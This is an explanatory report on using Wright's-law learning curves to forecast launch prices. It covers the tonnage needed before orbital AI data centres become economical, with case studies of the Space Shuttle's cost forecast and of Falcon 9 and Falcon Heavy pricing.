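# Launch cost learning curves and the mass to orbit needed before space-based computing pays

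## How a learning curve turns tonnes launched into a price forecast

An orbital data centre is a group of satellites that carry AI chips, run on sunlight and shed their heat through radiators. Several companies plan to build them because a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night, has almost continuous sunlight. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's Project Suncatcher, estimates that a solar panel in such an orbit receives up to eight times as much energy a year as one at a middle latitude on Earth. But every panel, chip and radiator has to be launched, and the satellites need replacing after about five years. At $3,600 per kilogram, the paper's figure for SpaceX's partly reusable Falcon 9 rocket, launching a Starlink communications satellite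 costs about five times as much, per kilowatt of solar power and year of service, as the highest power bill the paper cites for American data centres. That launch cost falls in proportion to the price per kilogram.

Wright's law is the observation that the unit cost of many goods falls by a roughly constant percentage each time their total output to date doubles. If tonnes launched stand in for output, the law turns a forecast of tonnage into a forecast of launch price. It also works in reverse, giving the tonnage that must be launched before the price falls to a chosen level. The Google team used it this way to produce the best-known estimate of this kind, that SpaceX would have to launch another 370,000 tonnes to reach $200 per kilogram by about 2035.

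### Cost, price and the kilogram

Launch cost is what the launch company spends to fly a mission, and launch price is what the customer pays. The two can differ widely. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimated that Starship, the SpaceX rocket whose two stages are both meant to land and fly again, could cost the company less than about $60 per kilogram if every component flew ten times. Adding a 75% profit margin, the highest estimate for SpaceX today, gave them a price just under $250 per kilogram. Both figures are for low Earth orbit (LEO), the region below about 2,000 km, which is the usual reference for launch costs and prices.

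The operator of an orbital data centre pays the launch company's price, so a forecast of the company's costs is only partly useful. But prices depend on competition as well as know-how. A new rival can force them down when nobody has learned anything, and a company with few rivals can keep them high while its costs fall. The Google team fitted its learning curve to SpaceX's prices. In *From Sputnik to Starship*, Terzi and Nicoli (2026) instead fitted theirs to estimated costs for launches worldwide, and they warn that a near-monopolist has good reason to keep the savings.

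The price per kilogram also depends on the payload used to calculate it. Our World in Data's *Cost of space launches to low Earth orbit* describes the usual practice, which is to divide the cost of a dedicated launch by the most the rocket can carry, but few customers fill a rocket. Suppose a Starship flight sells for a hypothetical $20 million. At the 200-tonne payload that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give for Starship, the price is $100 per kilogram. Terzi and Nicoli estimate that 80 flights could lift 9,100 tonnes, or about 114 tonnes each, which raises the price to about $175. A customer whose bulky satellites fill the hold at 50 tonnes pays $400 per kilogram.

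### From a price to a tonnage

Theodore Wright, an aerospace engineer, published his observation in 1936 from the cost of building aeroplanes. Written for launches, it is:

P = P₀ × (M / M₀)^(−b)

Here M₀ is the cumulative payload mass launched so far and P₀ is today's price, which together give the curve's starting point. M and P are the cumulative mass and price at a later date, and b is a positive number that sets how steeply the price falls. Each doubling of M multiplies the price by 2^(−b), so the price falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. If b is 0.322, then 2^(−b) is 0.80 and the learning rate is 20%. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the relation is a straight line with slope −b, and researchers usually estimate b by fitting such a line to past data.

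To find the mass at which the price reaches a chosen target, put the target P∗ in place of P and call the unknown mass M∗:

P∗ / P₀ = (M∗ / M₀)^(−b)

Turning the left-hand fraction upside down removes the minus sign:

P₀ / P∗ = (M∗ / M₀)^b

Raising both sides to the power 1/b and multiplying by M₀ then gives the threshold mass:

M∗ = M₀ × (P₀ / P∗)^(1/b)

At a 20% learning rate, 1/b is about 3.1, so cumulative mass must grow by a factor of 2^3.1, or about 8.6, to halve the price. A company that has launched 2,000 tonnes and charges $4,000 per kilogram would have to bring its total to about 17,200 tonnes to reach $2,000, and to about 148,000 tonnes to reach $1,000. The first $2,000 reduction would take about 15,000 tonnes of additional launches, and the next $1,000 would take about 131,000.

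A few points on the learning rate move the answer a great deal, as the same imaginary company shows:

| Learning rate | b | Growth in cumulative mass that halves the price | Threshold mass for $1,000 per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.234 | 19.2 times | 739,000 tonnes |
| 20% | 0.322 | 8.6 times | 148,000 tonnes |
| 25% | 0.415 | 5.3 times | 56,000 tonnes |

The starting point matters nearly as much. At a 20% learning rate, the formula raises P₀ to the power 3.1, so a starting price that is 10% too high adds about a third to the threshold mass. The threshold mass is also proportional to M₀, so the choice of whose launches to count can change it substantially.

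Atouife and Jenkins (2026), in *The structure of technological learning*, faced this question with electrolysers, machines that split water into hydrogen and oxygen. They calculated how much capacity the world would have to install before the core of one newer Western design cost $100 per kilowatt, assuming a constant 20% learning rate. If only the newer design's 1.1 gigawatts of installed capacity count as experience, the answer is 287 gigawatts. If an older design's 22.6 gigawatts count too, the starting total is 23.7 gigawatts and the answer is 6,180 gigawatts, because each doubling of a larger base requires more new capacity. The second answer is about 21.5 times the first, the same as the ratio of the starting totals, as the formula for M∗ implies. Rocket forecasters face the same choice. They could start Starship's curve from its own first payloads, from everything SpaceX has launched,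 or from everything anyone has launched since the 1950s, and Wright's law doesn't specify which is right.

### Learning curves and experience curves

Many writers use "learning curve" and "experience curve" interchangeably, but Terzi and Nicoli distinguish them. A learning curve describes how one product family gets cheaper as its maker standardises the work and produces on a larger scale. An experience curve describes how costs fall across a whole industry, so it also includes the effects of new processes, market shifts and switches to better products. The distinction matters for rockets because the same formula can fit both curves at very different rates. Terzi and Nicoli found that cost falls 21.2% per doubling of cumulative payload across all the world's launches since 1960, but about 6% within a single rocket family.

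At a learning rate of 21.2%, halving the cost takes about 7.5 times the cumulative mass, while at 6% it takes about 2,400 times. So a company that keeps flying the same rocket should expect tonnage alone to reduce its costs very little, and a forecaster who extends the industry-wide curve is assuming that better rockets will keep arriving at roughly the historical pace. That may well be right, but it depends on engineering projects, and tonnage is only a rough stand-in for them.

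### The forecasting record outside spaceflight

Researchers have tested Wright's law on other products by hindcasting, which means fitting a model to data up to some past year and comparing its forecast with what followed. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for 62 technologies, among them transistors, aluminium and beer, with between 10 and 39 years of data on each. They compared several formulas. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but a much simpler rule, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year whatever the output, came close behind. (They call the simpler rule Moore's law, after the famous trend in computer chips.)

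The errors were large enough to matter, and they grew as forecasts reached further ahead. Nagy and colleagues measured the errors on a logarithmic scale and found that their square root rose by about 0.025 for each additional year ahead. For example, using data on home solar power up to 2009 and the simpler year-by-year rule, they forecast a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. Their forecast for 2030 was 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

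A yearly trend that ignores output predicts costs almost as well as Wright's law because, as Nagy and colleagues found, total output tends to grow exponentially. If output grows steadily and cost falls steadily, cost plotted against output follows Wright's law whether or not output caused the fall. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison with 51 technologies and a better account of the errors. Wright's law beat the yearly trend only slightly, and when one missed, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount. The researchers also gave Wright's law the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster doesn't have. Someone forecasting launch prices has to guess the future tonnage too, which adds the error in that guess to the error in the curve.

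Any claim that launching a certain tonnage will lower the price to a certain level depends on whether experience itself reduces costs. In principle, a researcher could separate the effect of experience from the effect of passing time by putting both into one regression, but Clancy explains in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun* that the two hardly ever vary independently in real data. If research, better materials and competition bring launch prices down year by year, flying extra tonnes will not speed the decline much. Causation can also run the other way, since cheaper launches attract more payload. Lafond and colleagues regard the correlation between cost and cumulative output as well established but the causal link as unproven.

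For solar panels, with about 40 years of data behind the curve, their error formula gives a typical error (one standard deviation) of a factor of about 1.8 in either direction for a forecast ten years ahead. With only five yearly changes to learn from, the factor would have been about 2.5. If launch prices turned out 1.8 times higher than forecast, reaching the threshold price at a 20% learning rate would take about six times the tonnage. A tonnage target is therefore much less certain than the price forecast it comes from, and three significant figures would overstate its precision.

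Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the yearly trend rather than Wright's law, but their results help show how far any smooth extrapolation can be trusted. They made more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon about as their statistical model predicted. Beyond about 11 years, there were signs that actual costs fell somewhat more slowly than forecast. For solar panels, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that the 2030 price would be no lower than the 2013 price.

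Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically clear decline. The 13 included nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive, and crude oil. The forecasting record therefore covers only products already known to be getting cheaper. Launch has a history of falling costs, but a new rocket has no cost history of its own.

Launch forecasters often cite solar panels. Our World in Data gives their learning rate as 20%, while Lafond and colleagues estimated 23% and noted that earlier studies averaged 20.2%. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point to solar as a precedent for holding a rate near 20% for more than forty years. The precedent is real, but solar is a favorable example. In the data that Lafond and colleagues assembled, the estimates are about 5% per doubling for wind turbines and 45% for transistors, and they think the old rule of thumb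 of 20% for everything almost surely came from a biased sample. Rates can also change over time. For five of the eight energy-related technologies that Wei, Smith and Sohn studied, costs began to fall faster per doubling partway along the curve.

Still, the alternatives to experience curves are not obviously better. Meng and colleagues found in 2021 that experience curves had forecast the cost of energy technologies better than panels of experts had. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites this result but cautions that new technologies rarely have enough data for a curve. Farmer and Lafond mention that expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

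### Why rockets fit awkwardly

Wright's law is based on the number of aeroplanes a factory had built. It suits throwaway rockets fairly well, because every flight uses up a new rocket and so the tonnes launched and the rockets built rise together. With reusable rockets, the tonnage can grow with little new production. Putting 1,000 tonnes in orbit, 20 tonnes at a time, takes fifty rockets if each flies once, but only two if each flies 25 times. Factory workers then get almost no practice, and most of the practice goes to the people who inspect, repair and refuel the rockets between flights. There is no particular reason why the cost of their work should fall at the rate that the cost of aircraft assembly did. Falcon 9 is somewhere between the two cases, since SpaceX recovers its booster and its fairing (the nose cone that shields the payload) but builds a new upper stage for every flight.

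Much of the saving from reuse also comes from spreading the cost of building the rocket over more flights, so each additional flight saves less. Flying a rocket twice instead of once halves the hardware cost per flight, while flying it 51 times instead of 50 barely changes it. Every flight still needs propellant, which the Google team estimates at around $8 per kilogram of payload for Starship. Wright's formula has no such floor, so its price keeps falling towards zero as long as M keeps doubling.

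Launch prices also fall in steps. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compared SpaceX's lowest prices with the cumulative mass it had launched, the big drops came with new rockets, first Falcon 9 and then Falcon Heavy, which is essentially three Falcon 9 boosters strapped together. A new rocket can be cheaper per kilogram before it has carried anything, because its designers made it bigger or made more of it recoverable. Earlier launches helped to pay for the design and taught its engineers, so experience does lower prices, but less smoothly than the formula describes. With so few steps to fit, the slope depends on which rocket the fit starts from. The Google team tried starting from Falcon 1, the first Falcon 9 and the reusable Falcon 9, and got learning rates between about 18% and 24%. Halving the price takes about eleven times the cumulative mass at 18%, and a little under six times at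 24%.

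## The Space Shuttle: the forecast of the 1970s and the cost that followed

In the early 1970s NASA expected the Space Shuttle to bring the largest drop in launch costs yet. The orbiter, the winged stage that carried crew and cargo, would glide back to a runway and fly again a few weeks later. In a speech in October 1969, George Mueller, NASA's head of human spaceflight, had set the goal of cutting the cost of delivering payload to orbit from about $1,000 a pound on the Saturn V moon rocket to between $20 and $50 a pound, or roughly $45 to $110 per kilogram. *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer, 1999) quotes the speech and follows the estimates that NASA made over the next two and a half years. Those estimates relied little on Wright's law. Engineers added up the cost of a flight, planners supplied the number of flights, and NASA calculated the saving from those figures.

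### The case for building it

NASA hired a consulting firm, Mathematica, to work out whether a reusable vehicle would pay for itself. Klaus Heiss directed the study with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They estimated what it would cost to fly all the missions that NASA, the military and commercial customers might want in the 1980s, first on throwaway rockets and then on a Shuttle. The difference, discounted at 10% a year, was the most that NASA could spend on creating the Shuttle without losing money.

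Their first report, in May 1971, covered a Shuttle with two fully reusable stages, which would cost $12.8 billion to develop and equip, and under $5 million per flight. The White House budget office would not fund it, so NASA's contractors turned to cheaper designs, in which the orbiter drew its propellant from a throwaway tank and took off with the help of boosters. In *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System*, Heiss and Morgenstern (1972) estimated that such a Shuttle would cost $7.5 billion in 1970 dollars, including five orbiters. They calculated that its savings would justify spending $10.2 billion if it flew 514 times between 1979 and 1990, and $13.9 billion if extra military missions raised the total to 624. It would break even at 25 to 30 flights a year, and those totals averaged 43 and 52. This margin looked comfortable, especially as the American programme of the late 1960s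 had launched the equivalent of about 61 Shuttle flights a year.

Most of the forecast saving came from satellites. In the undiscounted accounts for 514 flights, the Shuttle would save about $4.0 billion on launches compared with a new family of throwaway rockets, less than the extra $5.5 billion it would cost to develop. Cheaper satellites would save another $6.5 billion. Heiss and Morgenstern expected crews to bring satellites home and engineers to refurbish them for about 39% of the price of new ones. Because the payload savings were so large, they could accept a launch cost of up to about $10 million per flight.

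Their work influenced the decision directly. According to NASA officials' recollections, reported by Heppenheimer, George Shultz, the head of the budget office, phoned Morgenstern during a meeting about the Shuttle on 3 January 1972 and then approved the full-size version. One official added that NASA had made sure beforehand that Morgenstern was ready for such a call. President Nixon announced the programme on 5 January.

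### $160 a pound, or $3,500

By March 1972 NASA had chosen solid-fuel boosters and estimated a cost of $10.4 million per flight. At the Shuttle's full load of 65,000 pounds (29,500 kg), that is $160 per pound, or about $350 per kilogram, in 1971 dollars. NASA gave Congress the $160 figure as an index of efficiency, compared with $900 to $5,600 per pound for existing rockets.

Senator Walter Mondale asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending for Congress, to check the numbers. In *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973), GAO kept NASA's cost estimates and its plan for 581 flights, but added the $8.1 billion for developing and buying the system. It then divided the total by the weight that the planned missions would carry, which averaged about 12% of capacity, and got $3,500 per pound. Existing throwaway rockets would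 have done the same work for $3,100 per pound, and an improved family of them for $2,600.

Even before any overruns or accidents, $3,500 was 22 times the $160 forecast. Development and procurement account for a factor of about 2.7, and the partly empty cargo bay for a factor of about 8. NASA objected that the calculation had no place in a cost-benefit study. GAO agreed, but pointed out that NASA had published a cost per pound first.

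NASA's better argument was that the Shuttle would fly for a long time, spreading its development cost over more years. GAO tested this by discounting all costs at 10% a year. Up to 1990, the Shuttle programme would cost $14.4 billion, compared with $14.2 billion for existing rockets and $13.4 billion for improved ones. The Shuttle became the cheapest option only when GAO extended the comparison to 2020, and then by a small margin.

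The number of flights was the weakest part of the forecast, and some people knew it at the time. GAO noted that NASA's planned total had risen from 581 flights to 779 in about a year, and suggested that this number might be more uncertain than the cost of the vehicles. A White House panel led by Alexander Flax, president of a Pentagon think tank, had already examined an earlier design in October 1971. The panel estimated that at 40 flights a year the Shuttle would save $280 million annually on launches, but only $60 million if its operating cost doubled. Heppenheimer quotes a member of the panel's staff who later told an interviewer that nobody had believed the list of missions.

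### What the Shuttle cost

NASA's *Space Shuttle*, a fact sheet from February 1972, forecast that regular service would begin before 1980. The Shuttle first flew in April 1981 and last in July 2011. It made 135 flights, about 4.5 a year, with a peak of nine in 1985. Two flights ended in the loss of the orbiter and its crew, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

Michigan Public's *Shuttle legacy grand though not what was planned* (2011) reports that Roger Pielke Jr., who studies science policy, put the Shuttle's total cost at about $200 billion in 2010 dollars, which works out at roughly $1.5 billion per flight. His earlier estimate, in *Total Tally of Shuttle Fleet Costs Exceed Initial Estimates*, was $173 billion for an expected 134 flights. If that estimate is in 2004 dollars, like the budget figures behind it, the two agree, because inflation to 2010 brings $173 billion to almost exactly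 $200 billion.

The Shuttle's usual cost per kilogram comes from dividing $1.5 billion per flight by the weight of a full load. Jones (2018), in *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost*, used 27,500 kg and got $54,500. The other common figure, about $61,700, is the same cost per kilogram in 2018 dollars. Both figures include development and operations and assume that every flight was full.

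GAO's *Space Transportation* (1993) gives a much lower average cost per flight of $413.5 million for fiscal year 1993. That figure covers most operating costs but none of the $30.2 billion that NASA had spent on development, reusable hardware and facilities.

Setting the forecast beside the outcome therefore takes some care. NASA's $160 per pound left out development, so the fair comparison is with operating costs alone. To compare the full costs, the $16.1 billion that GAO derived from NASA's estimates for 581 flights, or $27.7 million each, is the right forecast. American consumer prices rose about 5.4-fold between 1971 and 2010. In 2010 dollars per kilogram, at full payload, the comparison is:

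| What the figures cover | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating costs only | $1,900 | $22,700 | 12 |
| Operating costs, development and equipment | $5,100 | $54,500 | 11 |
| Forecast without development, outcome with it | $1,900 | $54,500 | 29 |

The outcome in the top row uses the 1993 budget, when NASA was maintaining the capacity for eight or nine flights a year, so it understates the cost in years with fewer flights. For either kind of cost, the Shuttle's outcome was more than ten times the forecast. The ratio of 29 is higher because it compares a forecast of one kind of cost with an outcome of the other.

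### Where the forecast went wrong

Some costs recur with every flight, such as a new propellant tank, and others stay the same however often the Shuttle flies. If F is the fixed cost per year, n the number of flights per year and v the extra cost of one more flight, then:

cost per flight = F / n + v

NASA told GAO that dropping one flight from the 1993 schedule would save $44.4 million, which gives v. The rest of the $413.5 million average, about $369 million, is each flight's share of the fixed cost. If NASA flew eight times that year, F was about $2.95 billion. Michigan Public quotes Pielke as saying that NASA had promised 48 flights a year in the early 1970s, and spreading the same fixed cost over 48 flights, over eight, and over the 4.5 that NASA averaged gives these figures in 1993 dollars:

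| Flights per year | Share of fixed cost | Total cost per flight | Cost per kilogram at 27,500 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | $62 million | $106 million | $3,900 |
| 8 | $369 million | $414 million | $15,000 |
| 4.5 | $656 million | $701 million | $25,500 |

With the same hardware and workforce, each Shuttle flight costs 6.6 times as much at 4.5 flights a year as at 48. Starship's cost targets also depend on spreading fixed costs over many flights, with a much larger number planned.

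The low flight rate explains only part of the overrun. NASA's forecast of $10.4 million per flight is about $37 million in 1993 dollars, and even at 48 flights a year, each flight would have cost nearly three times that. The real overrun would have been larger, because the people and equipment NASA kept for eight or nine flights a year could not have handled 48. Adding one more flight, however, cost $44.4 million, only about 20% above the forecast. NASA's estimate was therefore close for the tanks, propellant and other items that each launch uses up, but far too low for keeping the system ready to fly.

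Most of that standing cost was labor. In 1973 GAO found that NASA expected to launch the Shuttle with fewer workers than the Air Force needed for the Titan IIIC, a smaller rocket with no crew. NASA also expected to maintain the Shuttle with about as many workers as the C-5A cargo plane required, though the Shuttle cost more than twice as much to buy as either. The auditors thought both assumptions optimistic. They also noted that NASA's estimate left out continuing engineering support from the orbiter's manufacturer once regular flights began. By 1993 NASA attributed about 90% of a flight's operating cost to fixed expenses.

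Refurbishment raised costs and limited the flight rate. NASA had told GAO that three orbiters could handle the 581-flight programme with two shifts a day and weekends off, which meant launching each one about every three weeks. The shortest interval between launches of the same orbiter was 54 days, in 1985. After each flight, technicians had to inspect more than 20,000 heat-shield tiles, and for most of the programme they also removed the main engines. The Flax panel had warned that the operating cost would depend on heat-shield materials still in the laboratory and on an airline-style routine nobody had tried in spaceflight.

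A shortage of customers was probably not the main constraint in the early years, because NASA charged so little. NASA planned to charge one-third to two-thirds of the cost of a launch on existing American rockets, according to American Spacecraft's *More, Better, Cheaper*, the online text of a NASA book. Resources' *Space Transportation Policy* reports that subsidies covered an average of 50% to 75% of a flight's true cost under the prices NASA set from late 1982, and that production of throwaway rockets had almost stopped. The Shuttle's prices made it look like a great success, but launch costs stayed flat until the early 1990s, according to University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs set to plummet*. After the Challenger accident, the government took most commercial satellites off the Shuttle, which removed much of the traffic assumed in the forecast.

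Payload had a smaller effect on the published cost per kilogram, because the 27,500 kg Jones used is only 7% below the 29,500 kg NASA planned. Partial loads mattered far more, but GAO had found that NASA's plan already included them.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the Shuttle object that cost per kilogram assigns the cost of the whole flight to the cargo. A Shuttle usually also carried up to seven people, a robotic arm and, on some flights, a laboratory. Its crews repaired the Hubble Space Telescope on five missions and assembled much of the International Space Station, and they could bring large objects back to Earth. A cargo rocket does none of this, so a space programme that used one would also have to buy a crewed vehicle. NASA took this position early on, telling GAO in 1973 that economics was not the primary justification for the Shuttle.

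The objection is a good reason not to use $54,500 per kilogram as the price of ordinary freight, but it is a much weaker defence of the forecast. Heiss and Morgenstern wrote that their economic case did not depend on human spaceflight, and they based it on the missions of an uncrewed programme. They had also already counted the benefits of retrieving satellites, which made up the largest share of the projected savings, but crews brought back only a handful.

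### VentureStar

NASA tried again in 1996, when it chose Lockheed Martin to build the X-33, a half-size, suborbital test craft for VentureStar. VentureStar was to reach orbit in a single stage and return whole, with no tank or boosters to replace. The target was to cut the cost of reaching orbit from about $10,000 per pound to $1,000 per pound ($2,200 per kilogram). In November 1999 the X-33's lightweight composite hydrogen tank failed in a ground test. NASA stopped funding the project in March 2001, after spending about $900 million, and the X-33 never flew.

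## Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy: posted prices from 2011 to 2026

SpaceX made reuse work by attempting less than NASA had with VentureStar. It flew Falcon 9 as a throwaway rocket from 2010 while its engineers learned to land the booster, the large lower stage. They first succeeded in December 2015, and by 2017 SpaceX was reflying boosters routinely. Falcon 9 is therefore the best available test of what happens to prices when reuse succeeds. After inflation, a launch costs customers almost as much in 2026 as it did in 2011.

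### The Falcon 9 price list

According to the website New Space Economy, the posted price of a Falcon 9 launch rose from about $54 million in 2011 to about $74 million in early 2026. By then, American consumer prices were about 45% higher than in 2011, 30% higher than in 2018 and 11% higher than in 2022. The table uses these rates to convert each price into 2026 dollars.

| Year | Posted price | Price in 2026 dollars | Maximum payload | Price per kg as posted | Price per kg in 2026 dollars |
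|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $54 million | $78 million | 10.4 tonnes | $5,200 | $7,500 |
| 2018 | $62 million | $81 million | 22.8 tonnes | $2,700 | $3,500 |
| 2022 | $67 million | $74 million | 22.8 tonnes | $2,900 | $3,300 |
| 2026 | $74 million | $74 million | 22.8 tonnes | $3,200 | $3,200 |

The price per kilogram halved between 2011 and 2018 because SpaceX fitted stronger engines and bigger tanks, which more than doubled the payload. The 22.8-tonne payload is for a rocket that SpaceX does not recover, so reuse did not contribute to this fall. After 2018, when reuse was well established, the real price per kilogram fell only about 8%.

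The 2018 figure comes from Jones's NASA paper and reappears as "approximately $2,700 per kilogram" in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the company's first public sale of shares. SpaceX applies it to the first version of Falcon 9, from 2010, but Jones calculated it by dividing the 2018 price by the payload of a later, larger version. Customers of the first version paid about $5,200 per kilogram at full payload, and customers in 2026 pay about $3,200.

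Even $3,200 per kilogram is too low for most purposes, because SpaceX's standard price assumes that it recovers the booster, and landing the booster uses propellant that could otherwise lift cargo. Falcon 9 has carried at most about 17.5 tonnes while still landing its booster, which makes the price about $4,200 per kilogram. The Google team's figure of $3,600 for the partly reusable Falcon 9 is between these two.

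### Falcon Heavy's price and payload do not match

Falcon Heavy first launched in 2018. Its posted price, $97 million as of 2022, covers a launch of up to 8 tonnes to geosynchronous transfer orbit, the elongated path that many communications satellites follow on their way to a much higher orbit, with the boosters landing afterwards. To lift its maximum payload of 63.8 tonnes to LEO, SpaceX has to discard all three boosters. Dividing $97 million by 63.8 tonnes gives $1,520 per kilogram, less than half the Falcon 9 figure, but this combines the price of one type of launch with the payload of another.

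Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder and chief executive, put the price of that fully expendable launch at $150 million in 2018. That is about $2,350 per kilogram, or about $3,100 in 2026 dollars, which is hardly cheaper than Falcon 9. Musk also said that a launch that lands the two side boosters and discards the centre one would carry about 10% less payload and cost around $95 million, or roughly $1,650 per kilogram. That is the strongest case for Falcon Heavy as a cheap freight rocket, but it rests on a remark by Musk, not a posted price. None of the 11 Falcon Heavy launches up to March 2026 carried anything close to a full load to LEO.

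SpaceX's prospectus adds to the confusion by describing Falcon Heavy as partially reusable in the same sentence as its 64-tonne payload, while specifying that Falcon 9's 23-tonne payload is "when fully expendable". A learning curve that passes through $1,520 per kilogram will fall more steeply than the prices customers were offered.

### Buying by the kilogram

SpaceX also sells space on shared launches, known as rideshare, by weight, so the price per kilogram doesn't depend on how full the rocket is. When the programme began in 2019, SpaceX charged $1 million for up to 200 kg, or $5,000 per kilogram. By early 2026, according to New Space Economy, it charged $350,000 for up to 50 kg and $7,000 for each further kilogram. The price per kilogram had risen 40%, or about 10% after inflation. The smallest customers still pay less, because the minimum purchase has fallen from $1 million to $350,000.

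The rideshare price is for a sun-synchronous orbit, in which a satellite passes over each place at the same local time of day. Orbital data centres would use a dawn-dusk orbit, which is one of these. A rocket needs more propellant to get there than to the standard low orbit for which companies quote payloads, so it carries less. A data centre would not be launched 50 kg at a time, but $7,000 is the only posted price per kilogram for this kind of orbit.

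SpaceX (2026) reported in its second-quarter results that it flew 17 launches for customers in the first half of the year, carrying 132 tonnes in total. That is an average of 7.8 tonnes per launch, a third of Falcon 9's maximum. Launch services brought in $978 million, or about $7,400 per kilogram of customer payload, compared with about $6,500 in the first half of 2025. These per-kilogram figures are approximate because SpaceX may record some revenue in a different period from the launch. SpaceX averaged 14.9 tonnes on the 61 flights that carried its own payloads. An operator launching data-centre satellites in bulk would probably carry a similar mass per launch and pay about $5,000 per kilogram at the posted price.

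### Tonnage rose while the price stood still

SpaceX has meanwhile launched far more mass than any company before it. The annual totals below come from the unofficial SpaceX IPO Dashboard, and the quarterly totals come from SpaceX.

| Period | Launches | Tonnes to orbit | Tonnes per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 98 | 1,210 | 12.3 |
| 2024 | 138 | 1,699 | 12.3 |
| 2025 | 170 | 2,213 | 13.0 |
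| January to March 2026 | 40 | 556 | 13.9 |
| April to June 2026 | 38 | 485 | 12.8 |

The total mass SpaceX had launched more than quadrupled between the start of 2023 and the end of March 2026, to about 7,400 tonnes. The posted price did not change after inflation, which is hard to reconcile with any learning curve fitted to SpaceX's prices. Growth in the mass launched has also paused. SpaceX launched 1,041 tonnes in the first half of 2026, about 6% less than in the first half of 2025.

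### What SpaceX expected reuse to do

In 2011, Musk argued that rockets were expensive because companies threw them away, and that propellant made up only a small part of the cost. If rockets could fly repeatedly like aeroplanes, he said, the cost of reaching space might fall by as much as a factor of a hundred. In March 2016, a few months after the first landing, SpaceX's president Gwynne Shotwell made the more modest estimate that reusing the booster could cut the price to customers by about 30%. That would have lowered the $62 million launch price of the time to about $43 million, or $59 million in 2026 dollars. The actual price in 2026 is about 25% higher than $59 million.

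Booster reuse has worked at least as well as anyone promised, but the forecast was wrong about the price. SpaceX reports in its prospectus that more than 540 of its roughly 650 launches used a previously flown booster, and that it has reflown one booster 34 times. According to New Space Economy, the company has shown that its boosters can make up to 40 flights, although it spreads their cost over at most 25 in its accounts.

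### Why the price did not follow the cost

SpaceX attributed its 2022 price increase to inflation. Inflation is enough to account for the increases, since the posted price rose 19% between 2018 and 2026 while consumer prices rose about 30%. It does not explain why SpaceX passed on so little of the saving from reuse, which should have lowered the price over the same period.

SpaceX does not publish the cost of a Falcon 9 flight. Developments Today's *SpaceX Launches 29 More Starlink Satellites as Falcon 9 Prices Climb* (2026) puts it at roughly $15 million, without giving a basis. Musk gave the same figure in 2020 as the best-case marginal cost, meaning the extra cost of one more flight with a used booster, and most of it was for the new upper stage. Christopher Couluris, another SpaceX manager, said that year that a launch cost $28 million with everything included. The company's overheads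 probably explain much of the gap. At a price of $74 million, SpaceX would keep 80% if a flight cost $15 million and 62% if it cost $28 million, before allowing for inflation since 2020.

The company's accounts are consistent with this. In 2025 its space division had revenue of $4.1 billion and an operating loss of $657 million, after spending $3.0 billion on research and development for Starship. Without that spending, the division would have had an operating profit of about $2.3 billion, or 57% of its revenue. This is an imperfect measure of the Falcon margin, because the revenue includes astronaut flights and development contracts, but it suggests that some of the savings went to Starship and that Falcon customers are helping to pay for its development.

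Most of the savings, though, probably went to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. In the first half of 2026, 87% of the mass SpaceX launched was its own. The Primer Desk, an analysis site, describes the launch business as a captive supplier whose main purpose is to serve the rest of the company at cost. When a flight becomes cheaper to run, Starlink gets the full saving immediately, while outside customers save only as much as SpaceX chooses to lower its prices. Starlink and the services sold with it made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025.

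SpaceX plans to start deploying its own computing satellites as early as 2028. It could launch them at cost while charging rival operators of orbital data centres the market price.

SpaceX has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit every year since 2023, but most of that mass is Starlink satellites that no competitor had a chance to carry. Its share of launches sold to outside customers must be much smaller. The prices buyers pay when they have few alternatives are better evidence of its pricing power. In 2017 the US Air Force bought a Falcon 9 launch for a navigation satellite at $96.5 million, more than 50% above the $62 million list price, although military launches include extra services.

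### A model of learning and competition

To separate these influences, *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry* (Su, Yang and Sweeting, 2026) models the American market for government launches from 2002 to 2023. In the model, the government has twenty chances a year to buy a launch. Each time, suppliers submit bids, and the government picks a rocket or buys nothing. Suppliers gain know-how about a rocket by flying it, and lose about half of that know-how in a year without a launch. More know-how makes a flight cheaper for the supplier and more attractive to the government, which wants to avoid losing its satellites.

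The researchers had data on 267 government launches and a series of prices that they assembled from contracts, regulators' reports and the press. They had no cost data, so they assumed that cost falls 15% with each doubling of know-how, based on NASA estimates for the aerospace industry. They inferred the level of costs from prices and purchases by assuming that each supplier bids to maximise its profit, including the value of future experience.

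A launch supplier with a long record has lower costs but also a good reason to charge more. Using 1,934 government launches worldwide, Su and colleagues found that doubling the number of recent flights cuts a rocket's chance of failure by about a third. The government will pay for that reliability, and a doubling of know-how raises the amount it is willing to pay for a typical 15-tonne launch by about $25 million in 2010 dollars.

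In a separate regression on prices from many countries, a doubling of a rocket family's recent launches is associated with a price only about 1.4% lower. Reusable versions cost about 12% less than expendable ones after allowing for size and payload, well short of Shotwell's 30%. The regression cannot prove that experience caused the small decline, but it gives little support to the idea that customers' prices fall 15% or 20% with each doubling.

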